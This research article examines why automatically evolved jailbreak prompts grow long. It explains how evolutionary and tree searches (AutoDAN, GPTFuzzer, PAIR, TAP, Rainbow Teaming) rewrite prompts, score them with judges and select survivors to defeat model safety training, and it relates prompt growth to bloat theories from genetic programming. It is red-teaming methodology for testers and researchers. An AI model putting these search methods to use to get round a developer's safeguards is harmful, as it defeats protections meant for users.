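# Length drift and bloat in automatically evolved adversarial prompts

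## How automated prompt search works and what bloat means

An adversarial prompt is an input that a person writes, or a program searches for, to make a language model do what its developer trained it not to do. Researchers now leave much of the searching to programs, which try many candidate prompts on a model, score the answers and build new candidates from the prompts that scored best. The resulting prompts are often long and convoluted. Researchers in genetic programming, which evolves computer programs by variation and selection, noticed a similar tendency in the early 1990s. Their programs kept growing after they had stopped improving, and the researchers called this bloat. Long adversarial prompts look like another case of bloat, but a prompt can be long for other reasons, and telling the reasons apart requires some knowledge of how the searches work.

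### Targets, judges and success rates

The target is the model under attack in a test. The judge is a classifier or a second language model that scores whether the target's answer counts as a failure. Different judges make different mistakes. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, compared six judges with the majority verdict of three expert annotators on 100 prompts and answers. (A jailbreak is a successful adversarial prompt.) GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, 88% of the time, but counted 16% of the acceptable answers as failures. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, agreed 76% of the time. It wrongly flagged only 7% of the acceptable answers but missed 47% of the real failures. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because they preferred to undercount failures. A search repeats this scoring hundreds or thousands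 of times and keeps the prompts that score best, including some that scored well only because the judge was wrong.

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, but they use different denominators. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports the share of test questions on which a prompt template draws a forbidden answer, using either the single best template or any of the best five. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) reports the share of prompts in the final collection that succeed. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) divides by all attempted attacks. A 90% rate can therefore come from one template that works on 90 of 100 questions, or from 90 different prompts in a collection of 100. A result based on one template provides only one length to report, and that length may be due to chance.

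Yu and colleagues give four reasons to automate the search for adversarial prompts. Writing prompts by hand cannot keep up with the number of models and versions, it takes expertise and time, people overlook weaknesses, and each model update can leave old tests outdated. Chao and colleagues add that models need realistic stress tests before anyone relies on them where safety is critical. Automated search can also supply training data. Samvelyan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, ran their search against Meta's Llama models and then trained those models on the prompts it found, which made them more resistant to attacks they had not seen.

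### One round of an evolutionary search

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, give the general form of the loop. In round $t$ there is a population $P_t$ of candidates, each with a fitness $F$, the score by which the search decides what to keep and build on. The program then takes three steps:

- it selects parents, $M_t = S(P_t; F)$
- it applies operators to them to make offspring, $Q_t = V(M_t)$
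- it picks the survivors from old and new candidates together, $P_{t+1} = E(P_t \cup Q_t; F)$

An operator is a rule that makes new candidates from old ones: mutation changes one parent, crossover combines two.

Suppose a developer has trained a cooking assistant to give quantities only in grams, and a tester wants to find prompts that make it use cups. Fitness is a judge's score, from 0 to 1, for how clearly the answer uses cups. The search starts from two prompts, called seeds. "How much flour do I need for pancakes?" scores 0.1, and "I am cooking for four. Please give me a waffle recipe." scores 0.2. Mutation turns the pancake question into "My kitchen scales are broken. How much flour do I need for pancakes?", which scores 0.6. Crossover puts the first sentence of the waffle prompt before the original pancake question, and the result scores 0.2. If the population holds two prompts, the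 one about the scales survives with one of the two that scored 0.2, and the next round starts from that pair.

Nothing in this loop refers to length. Prompts get longer or shorter because the operators add or remove text, or because selection happens to favour longer or shorter candidates. Chance can also affect length. *ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025), an evolutionary search for prompts that draw toxic answers, scores each new prompt on a single answer from the target. A prompt that draws a toxic answer by chance can therefore survive into later rounds, along with any padding it contains.

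### One round of a tree search

A tree search has no crossover, so every candidate descends from exactly one parent. The standard example is Tree of Attacks with Pruning, or TAP, by Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*. Each round has four steps:

1. Branch: an attacker model writes several variations of each current prompt, with the earlier attempts in view.
2. Prune: an evaluator model discards variations that are unlikely to work.
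3. Query and score: the target answers the remaining prompts and the evaluator scores the answers. If one succeeds, the search stops and returns it.
4. Prune again: only the highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round.

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, a successor from 2026, describes the whole procedure as a beam search and the early pruning as a filter that removes prompts that have strayed from the request. It uses scores from 0 to 10 and writes $W$ for the number of prompts that survive a round. In the cooking test, with $W = 2$ and three variations per prompt, the attacker model writes six prompts. The filter drops one that has strayed into shopping advice, the target answers the other five, and the best two remain.

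With GPT-4 Turbo as the target, Mehrotra and colleagues succeeded on 84% of requests with the full method and on 48% without branching, when the attacker wrote only one variation per round. Without pruning, the success rate stayed within 12 points of the full method, but the search needed nearly twice as many queries. Neither pruning step is based on prompt length, though stopping at the first success limits length indirectly by giving text little time to accumulate.

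### When a language model does the rewriting

The random edits common in software testing suit binary or structured data, but Yu and colleagues point out that they produce broken sentences when applied to prose. The prompt searches therefore use a language model for most of the rewriting, which keeps the text fluent. Because the program samples the model's output at random, the same operator can produce different children from the same parent.

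Using a language model to rewrite prompts gives the designer less control over length. In genetic programming, the designer can calculate in advance the average change in size from swapping one branch of a program for another, but an instruction to a language model offers no such guarantee. Shelar and Desell give one example for each of their operators. Replacing a single word left a 15-word parent at 15 words, while an operator for changing style, whose options include both "verbose" and "concise", expanded the same parent to 45 words. A crossover operator joined two questions of 9 and 15 words end to end. These single examples don't establish averages, but they differ widely between operators in one system. Yu and colleagues had a related problem. Their model often failed to insert new material inside a template when told to, so they had the program add it at the front.

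A language model can also use the scores while it writes. In Chao and colleagues' method, the attacker model receives all earlier prompts, answers and scores, so part of the selection happens within the operator. Operator bias, the average change in length that an operator causes without selection, is simple to define for an edit that doesn't use scores, but harder to isolate when the rewriter has already received them.

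### The designs of 2023 and 2024

The best-known search methods are no longer current, but later work still builds on them and uses them as baselines. They differ most in where they start.

In *AutoDAN*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) start from a long handwritten prompt and have a language model write variations on it to fill the first population. They consider it essential that the variations not stray too far from the original. The highest-scoring prompts in each population pass to the next unchanged. The program picks the other parents at random, favoring those with higher fitness, then swaps sentences between them and has a model reword the results. A second level of the search replaces single words with near-synonyms from high-scoring prompts. Swapping sentences adds no text overall and replacing words adds very little, so most of an AutoDAN prompt's length probably comes from its starting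 text, and the rewording step is the most likely source of any change in length. AutoDAN's unusual fitness measure is the log-probability that the target opens its answer with a set phrase of compliance, so a sentence could raise a prompt's fitness without producing any more answers that a judge would count as failures.

GPTFuzzer, the system of Yu and colleagues, is modelled on fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program random inputs until it breaks. It starts from 77 handwritten templates, each with a blank for the question. Its five operators write a new template in the style of an old one, merge two templates, or reword, expand or shorten a single template. The program adds successful templates to the pool and discards the rest. This rule does not favour the shorter of two successful templates. Yu and colleagues value the shortening operator mainly for prompts that might exceed the target's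 input limit. One version of their rule for choosing which template to mutate reduces the reward for a success many generations removed from its seed. This discourages long lines of descent, but limits the length of the text only indirectly.

PAIR, from Chao and colleagues, needs no existing adversarial prompt. The attacker model proposes a prompt, the target answers, the judge scores the answer, and the attacker model tries again using the record of earlier attempts. Mehrotra and colleagues describe PAIR as roughly a single chain of their own tree search, without branching or pruning. Chao and colleagues usually ran 30 chains in parallel with at most three attempts in each, so a prompt has few chances to grow, although a single rewrite can make it long. The attacker model's instructions do contain sample responses, and it may copy their length and style.

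*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts 17 attack methods by several criteria, including whether they need an adversarial prompt as a seed. AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer need one, while PAIR and TAP do not.

Rainbow Teaming searches for prompts that are varied as well as successful. Samvelyan and colleagues keep an archive of prompts in a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles, with one prompt in each cell. In each step, the program draws a prompt from the archive and picks a cell to aim for. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell's category and then its style. If the result is too similar to its parent, the program drops it. Otherwise, the target model answers it, and a judge compares that answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The prompt that produced the more harmful answer takes the cell. After 2,000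 steps, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the archive succeeded against the Llama models. The judge compares only the answers, so it cannot penalize padding in a prompt. But the grid can use other axes, and Samvelyan and colleagues name prompt length as a possible one. An archive with that axis would have to include both short and long prompts.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Several newer systems still evolve prompt text. Dang and colleagues changed the archive so that each cell keeps every prompt above a fitness threshold. Against one target, this left 10,418 prompts instead of 100, which also provides far more material for studying length. *NAAMSE* (Pai, Shah and Patel, 2026) tests AI agents and uses the score to choose the next step. A weak result sends the search elsewhere, a middling one leads to similar prompts, and a strong one triggers mutation. It also scores responses to harmless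 requests, so that an agent that refuses everything does not look safe.

Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, group similar prompts into species because a search that maximises one score can concentrate on a few narrow lines of descent. They ran each configuration ten times with 2,000 evaluations per run, and the best prompts became less varied in meaning in every configuration. When one family of prompts takes over a population, the population's mean length moves to that of the family, even if no prompt in the family has grown longer.

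Other successors have changed what evolves. *Value Probes* (2026) applies beam search to whole conversations. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) evolves attack strategies instead of wording. In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) search over programs that generate the prompts, so bloat in its original sense could return in the programs' code. *Learning to Coordinate* (2026) describes another line of work, which optimises the whole testing system.

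Dong and colleagues object that studies often change the representation, fitness measure, feedback and query budget all at once, which makes it hard to isolate how much evolution itself contributes to success. For the same reason, comparing final prompt lengths across all these systems would reveal little about how evolution affects length.

### Growth, bloat and inherited length

*A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) defines bloat as "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness." Genetic programming researchers had seen the average program size in a population stay level for some generations and then climb steeply, typically with no matching rise in fitness. Large programs took a lot of computation to run, were hard to interpret and sometimes handled new cases poorly. Researchers had proposed several theories of the cause, but none was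 generally accepted by 2008.

Growth alone is not bloat under that definition, as Poli and colleagues say explicitly. Genetic programming typically starts from small random programs, which may have to grow before they can solve the problem at all. A prompt search that starts from a one-line request may likewise need to lengthen it, but this reason for growth applies less to a search that starts from a long handwritten prompt.

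In the cooking test, the sentence about the broken scales added five words and raised the score from 0.1 to 0.6, so that growth was useful. Suppose crossover in the next round also adds "I am cooking for four." The prompt grows from 13 words to 18 but still scores 0.6. If prompts like this one fill the population, mean length rises without any rise in fitness, which is bloat. Yu and colleagues describe a real case of useful growth. A template that had worked on one version of ChatGPT failed on the next, but it worked on both after they added text to it.

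Inherited length is length that was already there in the seed or template. Had the cooking search started from a 300-word story about a grandmother's kitchen and ended with prompts of 300 words, the results would be long without any growth. The story might be entirely useless, and it still would not be bloat. For a population, the bookkeeping is

$$\bar{L}_T = \bar{L}_0 + \Delta L,$$

where $\bar{L}_T$ is the mean length at the end, $\bar{L}_0$ the mean length of the seeds, and $\Delta L$ the length drift, meaning any change in mean length over the search, whatever its cause. Bloat is growth within that drift that brings no significant return. A drift of zero does not rule it out, because a search can cut 50 useful words from a seed and add 50 useless ones.

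An evolved template can inherit its success rate, as well as its length, from its seed. Before running any search, Yu and colleagues tried their 77 handwritten templates unchanged on 100 questions. The best single template got forbidden answers from ChatGPT on 99 of them and from Llama-2-7B-Chat on 20. Evolution could add almost nothing to that result on ChatGPT, so a long evolved template with a high success rate there may have got both from its seed.

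Testers still don't know whether length skews which weaknesses a search finds, or whether it makes those weaknesses less realistic as threats. A search that drifts towards elaborate stories may use all its attempts on them and never try a one-line question that would make the model fail just as badly. A developer who trains the model on the results would then prepare it for those stories. Few people would type several hundred words to get a forbidden answer, but the handwritten templates in these searches came from people who had posted them online, and a long text is as easy to paste as a short one. Shared patterns, rather than length, may also be what makes such prompts easy to detect. Chu and colleagues found that lightweight defences completely stopped the prompts from AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and a similar method, and attributed this to patterns the prompts share through their seeds.

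## Measuring prompt length and separating inherited length from growth

To separate inherited length from growth, a tester needs the seed's length and the lengths of the candidates in each generation. Most published work on adversarial prompts gives only final lengths, or none.

### Two searches that end at the same length

Suppose two testers try to make the cooking assistant use cups. One starts from a 550-token story about a grandmother's kitchen that ends in a 20-token question about flour, and the other starts from the question alone. (A token is the unit of text a model reads, usually a word or part of one.) Both searches run for 20 generations and end with prompts that average 600 tokens.

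| | Story as seed | Question as seed |
|---|---|---|
| Seed length | 550 | 20 |
| Final mean length | 600 | 600 |
| Absolute growth | 50 | 580 |
| Relative growth | 9% | 2,900% |
| Seed length as a share of final length | 92% | 3% |

The search that started from the story added very little length. Its prompts are long because someone wrote a long story, so a tester who wants shorter prompts should start by changing the seed.

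The search that started from the question shows a large length drift, which may not be bloat. A bare question about flour scored only 0.1 in the earlier example, so some of the 580 added tokens probably raised the score. The totals don't show when the text was added. One rewrite in the first generation could have wrapped the question in a 560-token scene, after which the length barely changed. Or the prompts could have gained about 29 tokens in every generation. A single jump suggests that the rewriting model tends to write prompts of a certain length, while a steady climb suggests a cause that acts in every generation.

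The story grew by 50 tokens, but that could be the result of cutting 300 and adding 350. An ordinary text-comparison tool will show how much of the seed remains in the final prompt.

Percentages can be misleading because some papers measure growth from the bare request instead of the full seed. By that measure, the prompts that came from the story also grew by 2,900%, and the two searches look identical. A percentage is useful only when reported with the seed's length and the absolute growth.

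### What to log

The simplest approach is to store the full text of everything the search produces and do the counting afterwards. The text takes up little space, and the model queries cost far more than the storage. The log should contain:

- for the run: the seed's text, its length with and without the request, every limit on length, and the rule for stopping
- for each candidate: its text, its length in tokens and characters, its generation, its parents, the operator, the score, and whether it succeeded, failed or fell to a filter
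- for each generation: the mean length of all new candidates, the mean length of the survivors, the length of the best candidate, and the number of candidates at the limit

Token counts depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens for a given model. In *LatentBreak*, Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025) report that 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests for testing models, average 15.4 tokens for gpt-oss-20B and 19.9 for Llama-2-7B. The second count is 29% higher for the same text. Language has a larger effect. In the comparison by Chu and colleagues, forbidden questions average 14.78 tokens in English and 38.06 after translation into a language that is rare in training data. An operator that translates prompts could therefore more than double their token count without adding any content. Within one run, length can be measured in either tokens or characters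 as long as the tokenizer and the language stay the same. Comparisons between target models should use characters or a single tokenizer for all of them.

The population's mean prompt length and the best candidate's length can change independently. The best candidate is a single prompt, so its length jumps whenever a different prompt replaces it. If the mean rises while the best candidate stays short, long prompts are becoming more common in the population without scoring higher than the short one.

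Mean length should cover all new prompts, including those that selection later removes. In ToxSearch, Shelar and Desell average fitness over all valid prompts before removing the weak ones, because leaving those out would inflate the average and could hide a decline. Selection would also bias mean length if long prompts tend to score differently from short ones. The log should include failed prompts for the same reason. Chu and colleagues plot average lengths separately for successful prompts, failed prompts and all prompts.

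Answer length needs a separate column from prompt length. *X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) gives a "mean length" in characters for each attack template. This is probably the length of the target's answers, since the paper's analysis of length concerns answers, but a hurried reader could take it for the length of the prompts.

None of this requires much programming. The search algorithm in *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025), which looks for shorter versions of existing prompts, already computes the population's mean prompt length in every generation and stops when the mean falls below a threshold.

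### How caps, filters and early stopping hide growth

A cap, or upper limit on prompt length, can hide growth. Suppose the mean length in one generation is 520 tokens and the operators then produce five prompts of 500, 560, 620, 700 and 820 tokens. Their mean is 640, so the real growth is 120 tokens. If the program rejects prompts over 600 tokens, only two remain, with a mean of 530, and the tester records growth of 10 tokens. If the program shortens them to 600 tokens instead, the mean is 572 and the recorded growth is 52 tokens.

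Some length caps are easy to overlook, such as the rewriting model's maximum output length and the target's maximum input length. Shelar and Desell ran both of their models with a context limit of 2,048 tokens, which is ample for one-line questions but could matter in a search that starts from a long template. If many candidates are just below some round number in length, a cap is probably limiting them.

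The length cap may still affect the result even when the best prompt is well below it. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) examines this in a much simpler setting, using models that predict binary sequences, where researchers can work out the theoretically best prompt for each cap. As the cap rose, the best length sometimes stayed the same and sometimes jumped to the new cap, almost unpredictably. A tester who tried only a few caps could conclude that short prompts are best when a slightly higher cap would have reversed the result. It is unknown whether adversarial prompts behave this way, but repeating a run with a higher cap is an easy check.

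If the fitness score penalizes length, the final prompt lengths also don't measure how far the prompts would have drifted without the penalty. The search in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025), for example, subtracts twice a prompt's length in tokens from its fitness.

Validity filters don't test for length, but their reasons for rejecting a prompt may correlate with it. ToxSearch discards a new prompt if the rewriting model refused to write it, ignored the instruction or produced something other than a question. The share discarded ranges from 0% to 56% depending on the operator, with about 5% for the operator that replaces a word with its antonym and about 41% for the one that changes the prompt's style. If style changes usually lengthen prompts as much as the published example did, the filter removes much of the growth before it reaches the population. Shelar and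 Desell don't report lengths, so their results don't show whether the discarded prompts were longer than the rest. A tester who logs discarded output should record the rewriting model's refusals separately, because a refusal isn't a prompt and its length would distort the average.

Early stopping can cause the opposite error, making prompts seem to grow when they don't. Suppose an attack program runs a separate search for each of two requests, one with 40-token prompts and the other with 100-token prompts, so the mean length is 70. If the first search succeeds and stops in generation 3, the mean over active searches rises to 100, although no prompt has changed. Many attack programs stop at the first success, so their later generations contain only the harder requests. Plotting each request separately avoids the problem, as does carrying each finished prompt's length forward to the final generation.

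### Do automated searches produce long prompts?

Prompt length varies greatly between attack methods. Mura and colleagues measured prompts from several attacks on the HarmBench requests. They tested most methods against 13 target models, but PAIR and TAP against only four. The ranges below show each method's shortest and longest average prompt length across its targets.

| Method | What it starts from | Mean tokens per prompt |
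|---|---|---|
| Bare requests | no search | 15.4–19.9 |
| GCG | request plus a suffix of fixed length | 35.5–40.9 |
| PAIR | request | 109.9–140.0 |
| TAP | request | 113.6–148.8 |
| SAA | fixed template plus a short suffix | 318.6–562.9 |
| AutoDAN | long handwritten prompt | 622.4–1,530.5 |

Automation alone doesn't make prompts long. GCG, an older method that uses the target's internal gradients, adds a fixed-length suffix of about 20 tokens to every request, so the length of its prompts cannot drift however long the search runs. The search that Mura and colleagues propose also keeps prompts short, with averages between 16.5 and 24.1 tokens.

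PAIR and TAP lengthen the request to roughly six or seven times its original size, adding between 94 and 129 tokens, about a paragraph. Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, found growth of a similar order when counting words. PAIR's successful prompts were longer than the original questions by an average of 20.1 words for GPT-3.5, 41.5 for GPT-4 and 38.1 for Gemini-Pro. A simpler method of repeated rewording added only 2.5, 7.9 and 19.8 words on the same models. Takemoto compared the two methods on questions where both had succeeded, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap. But this comparison leaves out failures, where a search runs longest and has the most opportunity to add text.

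Takemoto's averages also include questions to which PAIR added nothing, probably because the models answered them without any attack. That may be why PAIR's median for GPT-4, 52 words, is well above its mean. Typical growth on questions that needed an attack is therefore probably larger than the averages.

Comparing PAIR with TAP gives some indirect evidence about how prompts grow. In the runs that Mura and colleagues report, TAP could go ten rounds deep, while PAIR had only three attempts in each chain. If every round added text, TAP's prompts should be much longer than PAIR's. They were 25 tokens longer on Vicuna-13B, 16 longer on R2D2 and only 4 longer on Qwen-7B, and they were 2 tokens shorter on Llama-2-7B. This looks more like a jump in length in the first rewrite or two than steady growth. It isn't proof, because TAP stops as soon as its own evaluator reports a success, so many of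 the searches may have ended after a few rounds.

On a different set of 160 questions, Chu and colleagues found the same division between methods. Methods that start from human-written jailbreak prompts, including AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer, all produce prompts averaging more than 300 tokens, while those from PAIR and TAP are fairly short. The human-written prompts in the comparison average 676.79 tokens without any search, and the shortest of the three sets averages 382.78. Chu and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the methods to these seed prompts.

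That agreement makes the seed the best single predictor of final length in the published data. But the systems differ in other ways, so a cleaner test would run the same system twice, once from a short seed and once from a long one.

### How much of AutoDAN's length is inherited?

AutoDAN has the longest prompts in the table and is the most obvious candidate for bloat, but much of that length may come from its handwritten seed. The jailbreak prompts collected online for *Do Anything Now* (2023) average 555 tokens.

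Mura and colleagues give a rough figure of 500 tokens for the template in both SAA and AutoDAN prompts. It may describe SAA better, since SAA's average prompt lengths are mostly close to it. If AutoDAN's seed was also about 500 tokens, the search would have added roughly 100 tokens on Gemma-7B, where the prompts were shortest on average, and 1,000 on Llama-2-7B, where they were longest. The seed would then account for about four fifths of the average length on Gemma-7B and about a third on Llama-2-7B.

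The choice of baseline matters a great deal here. Mura and colleagues list AutoDAN's prompts for Mistral-7B as 4,545% longer than the bare request. Measured from a 500-token template with the request inside it, the increase is about 70%. (For two other targets, Llama-3.2-3B and gpt-oss-20B, the percentages for AutoDAN don't match the average lengths given elsewhere in the paper, so those figures need caution.)

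The table's strongest hint of real drift is AutoDAN's result on Llama-2-7B, where its prompts were longest, averaging 1,530.5 tokens. Its attack success rate there, the share of requests that the judge counted as successful, was 0%, so that average comes entirely from failed prompts. On Vicuna-13B, it succeeded on 89.3% of requests with an average of 951.1 tokens. The bare requests average 19.9 tokens on both models, so a difference in tokenizers is unlikely to explain the gap. AutoDAN normally stops once the target no longer refuses, so a search that keeps failing has more rounds in which to add text.

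AutoDAN's prompts average 873.3 tokens on the ordinary Mistral-7B, where it succeeded on 94.3% of requests, and 714.8 tokens on a version with an added defence, where it never succeeded. This is the opposite of the expected order if failure always led to longer prompts. However, these averages are not enough to determine whether failure lengthens prompts without the number of rounds that each search ran.

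Liu and colleagues ran an experiment close to one that would help separate inherited length from growth. They replaced AutoDAN's handwritten seed with a plain instruction to answer every question. Llama-2 then answered 27% of requests without a stock refusal phrase, compared with 42% for the handwritten seed. But they chose a replacement "of a comparable length", which was sensible for studying the seed's content but meant they couldn't observe how prompts grow from a short seed.

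AutoDAN produces its first population by rewriting a handwritten prompt, and any growth in that step is also easy to miss. The log should therefore record the handwritten prompt's length and the first population's mean length separately, and any difference should count as drift.

### No published length curves

The comparison with genetic programming depends on how prompt length drifts over time. A brief literature search in late 2026 found no plot of prompt length by generation for any evolutionary or tree-search attack, though one may exist. The most closely related papers plot or report other measures. Liu and colleagues show AutoDAN's loss by iteration. Kim and colleagues give success rates for five generations. In *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, Shelar and Desell (2026) plot the highest toxicity and the average fitness over 50 generations.

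In *An Evolutionary Black-Box Framework for Adversarial Prompt Generation in Large Language Models*, Sun and Karafili track fitness for 64 generations on one difficult request and find long plateaus. Plotting prompt length as well would have shown whether the prompts kept growing during those plateaus, a sign of bloat.

Their published settings at least allow a rough calculation. In one version of their search, each word chosen for mutation gains a neighbour with probability 0.15. If it doesn't, the program deletes it with probability 0.05. The expected change per mutated word is

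$$0.15 - 0.85 \times 0.05 = 0.1075 \text{ words}.$$

At most 45% of a prompt's words mutate in one generation, so mutation lengthens prompts by an average of at most about 4.8% per generation, or 46% over the search's maximum of eight generations. The true figure is probably much lower, because most candidates mutate far fewer words and the program adds fresh prompts in every generation. The calculation also leaves out selection, which could make prompts longer or shorter.

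Final lengths from this system would be especially misleading about growth. Sun and Karafili choose in advance how much extra text to put around the request for each target. They use 60 words plus 80 characters for Llama-2 with its standard system prompt, and three words plus three characters for Llama-3. The Llama-2 prompts would be longer even if evolution added nothing.

Mura and colleagues note that existing benchmarks don't account for each attack's token length, which may explain why so few authors report it. Some of the missing curves of length by generation may be recoverable. Kim and colleagues released logs that record the exact prompt in every trial, so anyone could compute them without querying a model again. They would have to subtract the conversation text that the program inserts into each template, since that text was there before the search began.

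## Why evolved programs grow: the theories from genetic programming

Genetic programming researchers have plotted how program size changes over generations, but research on adversarial prompts lacks such curves. In a conference tutorial, William Langdon describes a typical curve, in which mean program size often falls for the first one to three generations, then climbs steadily from about the tenth. There are at least four theories of why programs grow, and whether any of them applies to prompts must be tested separately.

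### Program trees, crossover and inactive code

Genetic programming usually stores a program as a tree. For example, a recipe calculator might use the formula flour × 4 + 0 × (salt + sugar). The plus sign between the two halves is the root of the tree, and each half is a branch. Every operation, ingredient and number counts as one node, so this tree has nine.

The branch "salt + sugar" is inactive code because the formula multiplies its result by zero, so no change to those three nodes can affect the answer. Poli and colleagues define inactive code, roughly, as code that a program never executes or whose output it discards. All other code is active. The zero in the recipe formula is active because changing it to a one would alter the answer, even though deleting the whole right half would not.

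Subtree crossover picks a random node in each of two parents, then replaces the branch starting at the first parent's node with a copy of the branch starting at the second's. If it replaces "salt + sugar" with a branch of 20 nodes, the formula grows from 9 nodes to 26 and still gives the same answer. If it replaces "flour" instead, the answer will almost certainly change.

Genetic operators work on the whole tree, while fitness depends only on the part that affects the output. In *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024) call the whole tree the genotype and its effective part the phenotype. In their terms, bloat is growth of the genotype. They extracted the phenotypes of trees evolved on five datasets and found them much smaller than the genotypes, which often grew unchecked.

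### Why growth requires selection

On average, subtree crossover removes as many nodes as it inserts. The children's expected mean size therefore equals the mean size of the parents that selection picks. Poli and colleagues express this as the size evolution equation:

$$E[\mu(t+1)] = \sum_{\ell} \ell \; p(\ell, t)$$

Here $\mu(t+1)$ is the mean size in the next generation, $\ell$ is a size, and $p(\ell,t)$ is the probability that selection picks a program of that size from generation $t$. The equation holds for any symmetric subtree crossover, meaning one where the choice of cutting points doesn't depend on which parent comes first. Subtracting the current mean gives the expected change:

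$$E[\mu(t+1) - \mu(t)] = \sum_{\ell} \ell \,\bigl(p(\ell,t) - \Phi(\ell,t)\bigr)$$

where $\Phi(\ell,t)$ is the share of the current population that has size $\ell$. If selection picks every size in proportion to its share, each bracket is zero and the expected mean stays put. For the mean to rise, selection must pick some of the larger sizes more often than their share and some of the smaller ones less often.

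Suppose a population has four candidates with lengths of 50, 100, 150 and 200 units and fitness values of 2, 4, 5 and 5. Selection is proportional to fitness, so each candidate's chance of selection is its fitness divided by the total fitness of 16.

| Size | Fitness | Share of population | Probability of selection | Size × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 6.25 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25 |
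| 150 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 46.875 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 62.5 |

The last column adds up to 140.6, so the expected mean rises from 125 to 140.6. George Price's covariance theorem, published in 1970 for the spread of genes, gives the same answer. For $N$ candidates with sizes $\ell_i$ and fitnesses $f_i$, and with bars marking averages,

$$\sum_i \ell_i \frac{f_i}{N\bar f} - \bar\ell \;=\; \frac{\overline{\ell f} - \bar\ell\,\bar f}{\bar f} \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, f)}{\bar f}.$$

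The sizes differ from their mean by −75, −25, 25 and 75, and the fitnesses differ from theirs by −2, 0, 1 and 1. Multiplying the pairs and averaging gives a covariance of 62.5. Dividing by the mean fitness of 4 gives a rise of 15.6.

Length itself does not affect selection in this calculation. The 200-unit candidate is no fitter than the 150-unit one, but it helps raise the mean length because both are fitter than the short candidates. This increase is not necessarily bloat, since the selected parents' mean fitness also rises, from 4 to 4.375. Growth becomes bloat when size and fitness keep varying together after the search has stopped finding better candidates. If all four candidates had the same fitness, the expected mean length would stay at 125 units, although chance could still change the actual mean in a population this small.

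In *Fitness Causes Bloat*, Langdon and Poli (1997) tested whether selection makes programs grow. They used the Santa Fe trail, a standard problem in which a simulated ant follows a twisting line of 89 food pellets across a 32 × 32 grid. The programs consist of instructions to move, turn and check for food ahead, and fitness is the number of pellets eaten. They compared runs with and without selection and concluded that selection caused the growth. They reached the same conclusion when they repeated the comparison with mutation. Banzhaf and Bakurov trace the finding back to Walter Tackett, who reported in 1994 that average growth was proportional to selection pressure and that bloat disappeared when the search ignored fitness.

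Tackett also showed that useless code can spread by hitchhiking, in which crossover copies it along with useful code that happens to sit next to it. Hitchhiking explains how a piece of useless code survives, but not why such code accumulates over the generations. For it to accumulate, longer programs must have some regular advantage over shorter ones, and the theories differ on what that advantage is.

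### Protection against disruption

According to the replication accuracy theory, which McPhee and Miller proposed in 1995, a program succeeds in evolution if its children behave like it. Most crossovers that change a good program's behaviour make it worse. A crossover that lands in inactive code doesn't change the program's behaviour, so a program with more inactive code has more children that are as good as itself. Those children inherit the inactive code, which accumulates over generations.

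Suppose two programs contain the same 20 active nodes, but one has 25 nodes and the other has 200. If crossover cuts at a random node, it hits active code 80% of the time in the short program and 10% of the time in the long one. If every hit does damage, 90% of the long program's children keep their parent's fitness, compared with 20% of the short program's, even though the two parents are equally fit. Some researchers therefore use "effective fitness", which adjusts a program's score for the damage operators are likely to do to its children.

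The best evidence that padding protects programs comes from very long runs. In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) evolved programs for the 6-multiplexer, a logic problem in which two of the six inputs determine which of the other four the program should output. A program's fitness was the number of the 64 possible input combinations it got right. Each population had 500 programs. Every parent was the fittest of seven programs drawn at random, and crossover was the only operator.

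In one typical run, a tree from generation 400 had 15,495 nodes, of which 111 affected its output, and a tree from generation 500 had 16,831, of which 141 did. The effective code was around the root, surrounded by nodes whose output never changed, like the "0 ×" in the recipe formula. Below those nodes were huge branches that had no effect. Every program in the population had already reached the top score at least once, in generation 312. Over the next 500 generations, 99.6% of children differed from their parents only in these branches. About 0.4% of those children lost fitness, compared with about 40% when crossover changed anything else.

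Padding clearly protected these programs, but it could have built up for some other reason and protected them as a side effect. Terence Soule and Robert Heckendorn reported a more direct test in their 2002 paper *An Analysis of the Causes of Code Growth in Genetic Programming*. They added mutations that replace a single node with another. Such a mutation can't change a program's size, but it can damage the program, so it should speed up growth only if growth is a response to damage. Growth did speed up, and they considered this strong evidence for the protection theory.

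Langdon, Soule and colleagues had earlier tested the same theory in various experiments and found it incomplete (*The Evolution of Size and Shape*, 1999). Protection may also hinder the search because, as Banzhaf and Bakurov point out, operators that rarely reach the active code can rarely improve it.

### Removal bias

The removal bias theory, proposed by Soule and James Foster in 1998, explains growth by where inactive code sits in a tree. Poli and colleagues explain that inactive code tends to be near the bottom, where branches are smaller than average. When crossover cuts out an inactive branch, the child keeps its parent's fitness, but the replacement can come from anywhere in the other parent, so it is larger on average. Children that keep their parent's fitness therefore tend to be larger than the parent.

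In the recipe formula, crossover can remove at most three nodes from "salt + sugar" without changing the answer, but it can insert a branch of any size there. Crossover doesn't change the mean size overall, because other crossovers remove large branches. Those cuts usually remove active code too, and selection then discards the children.

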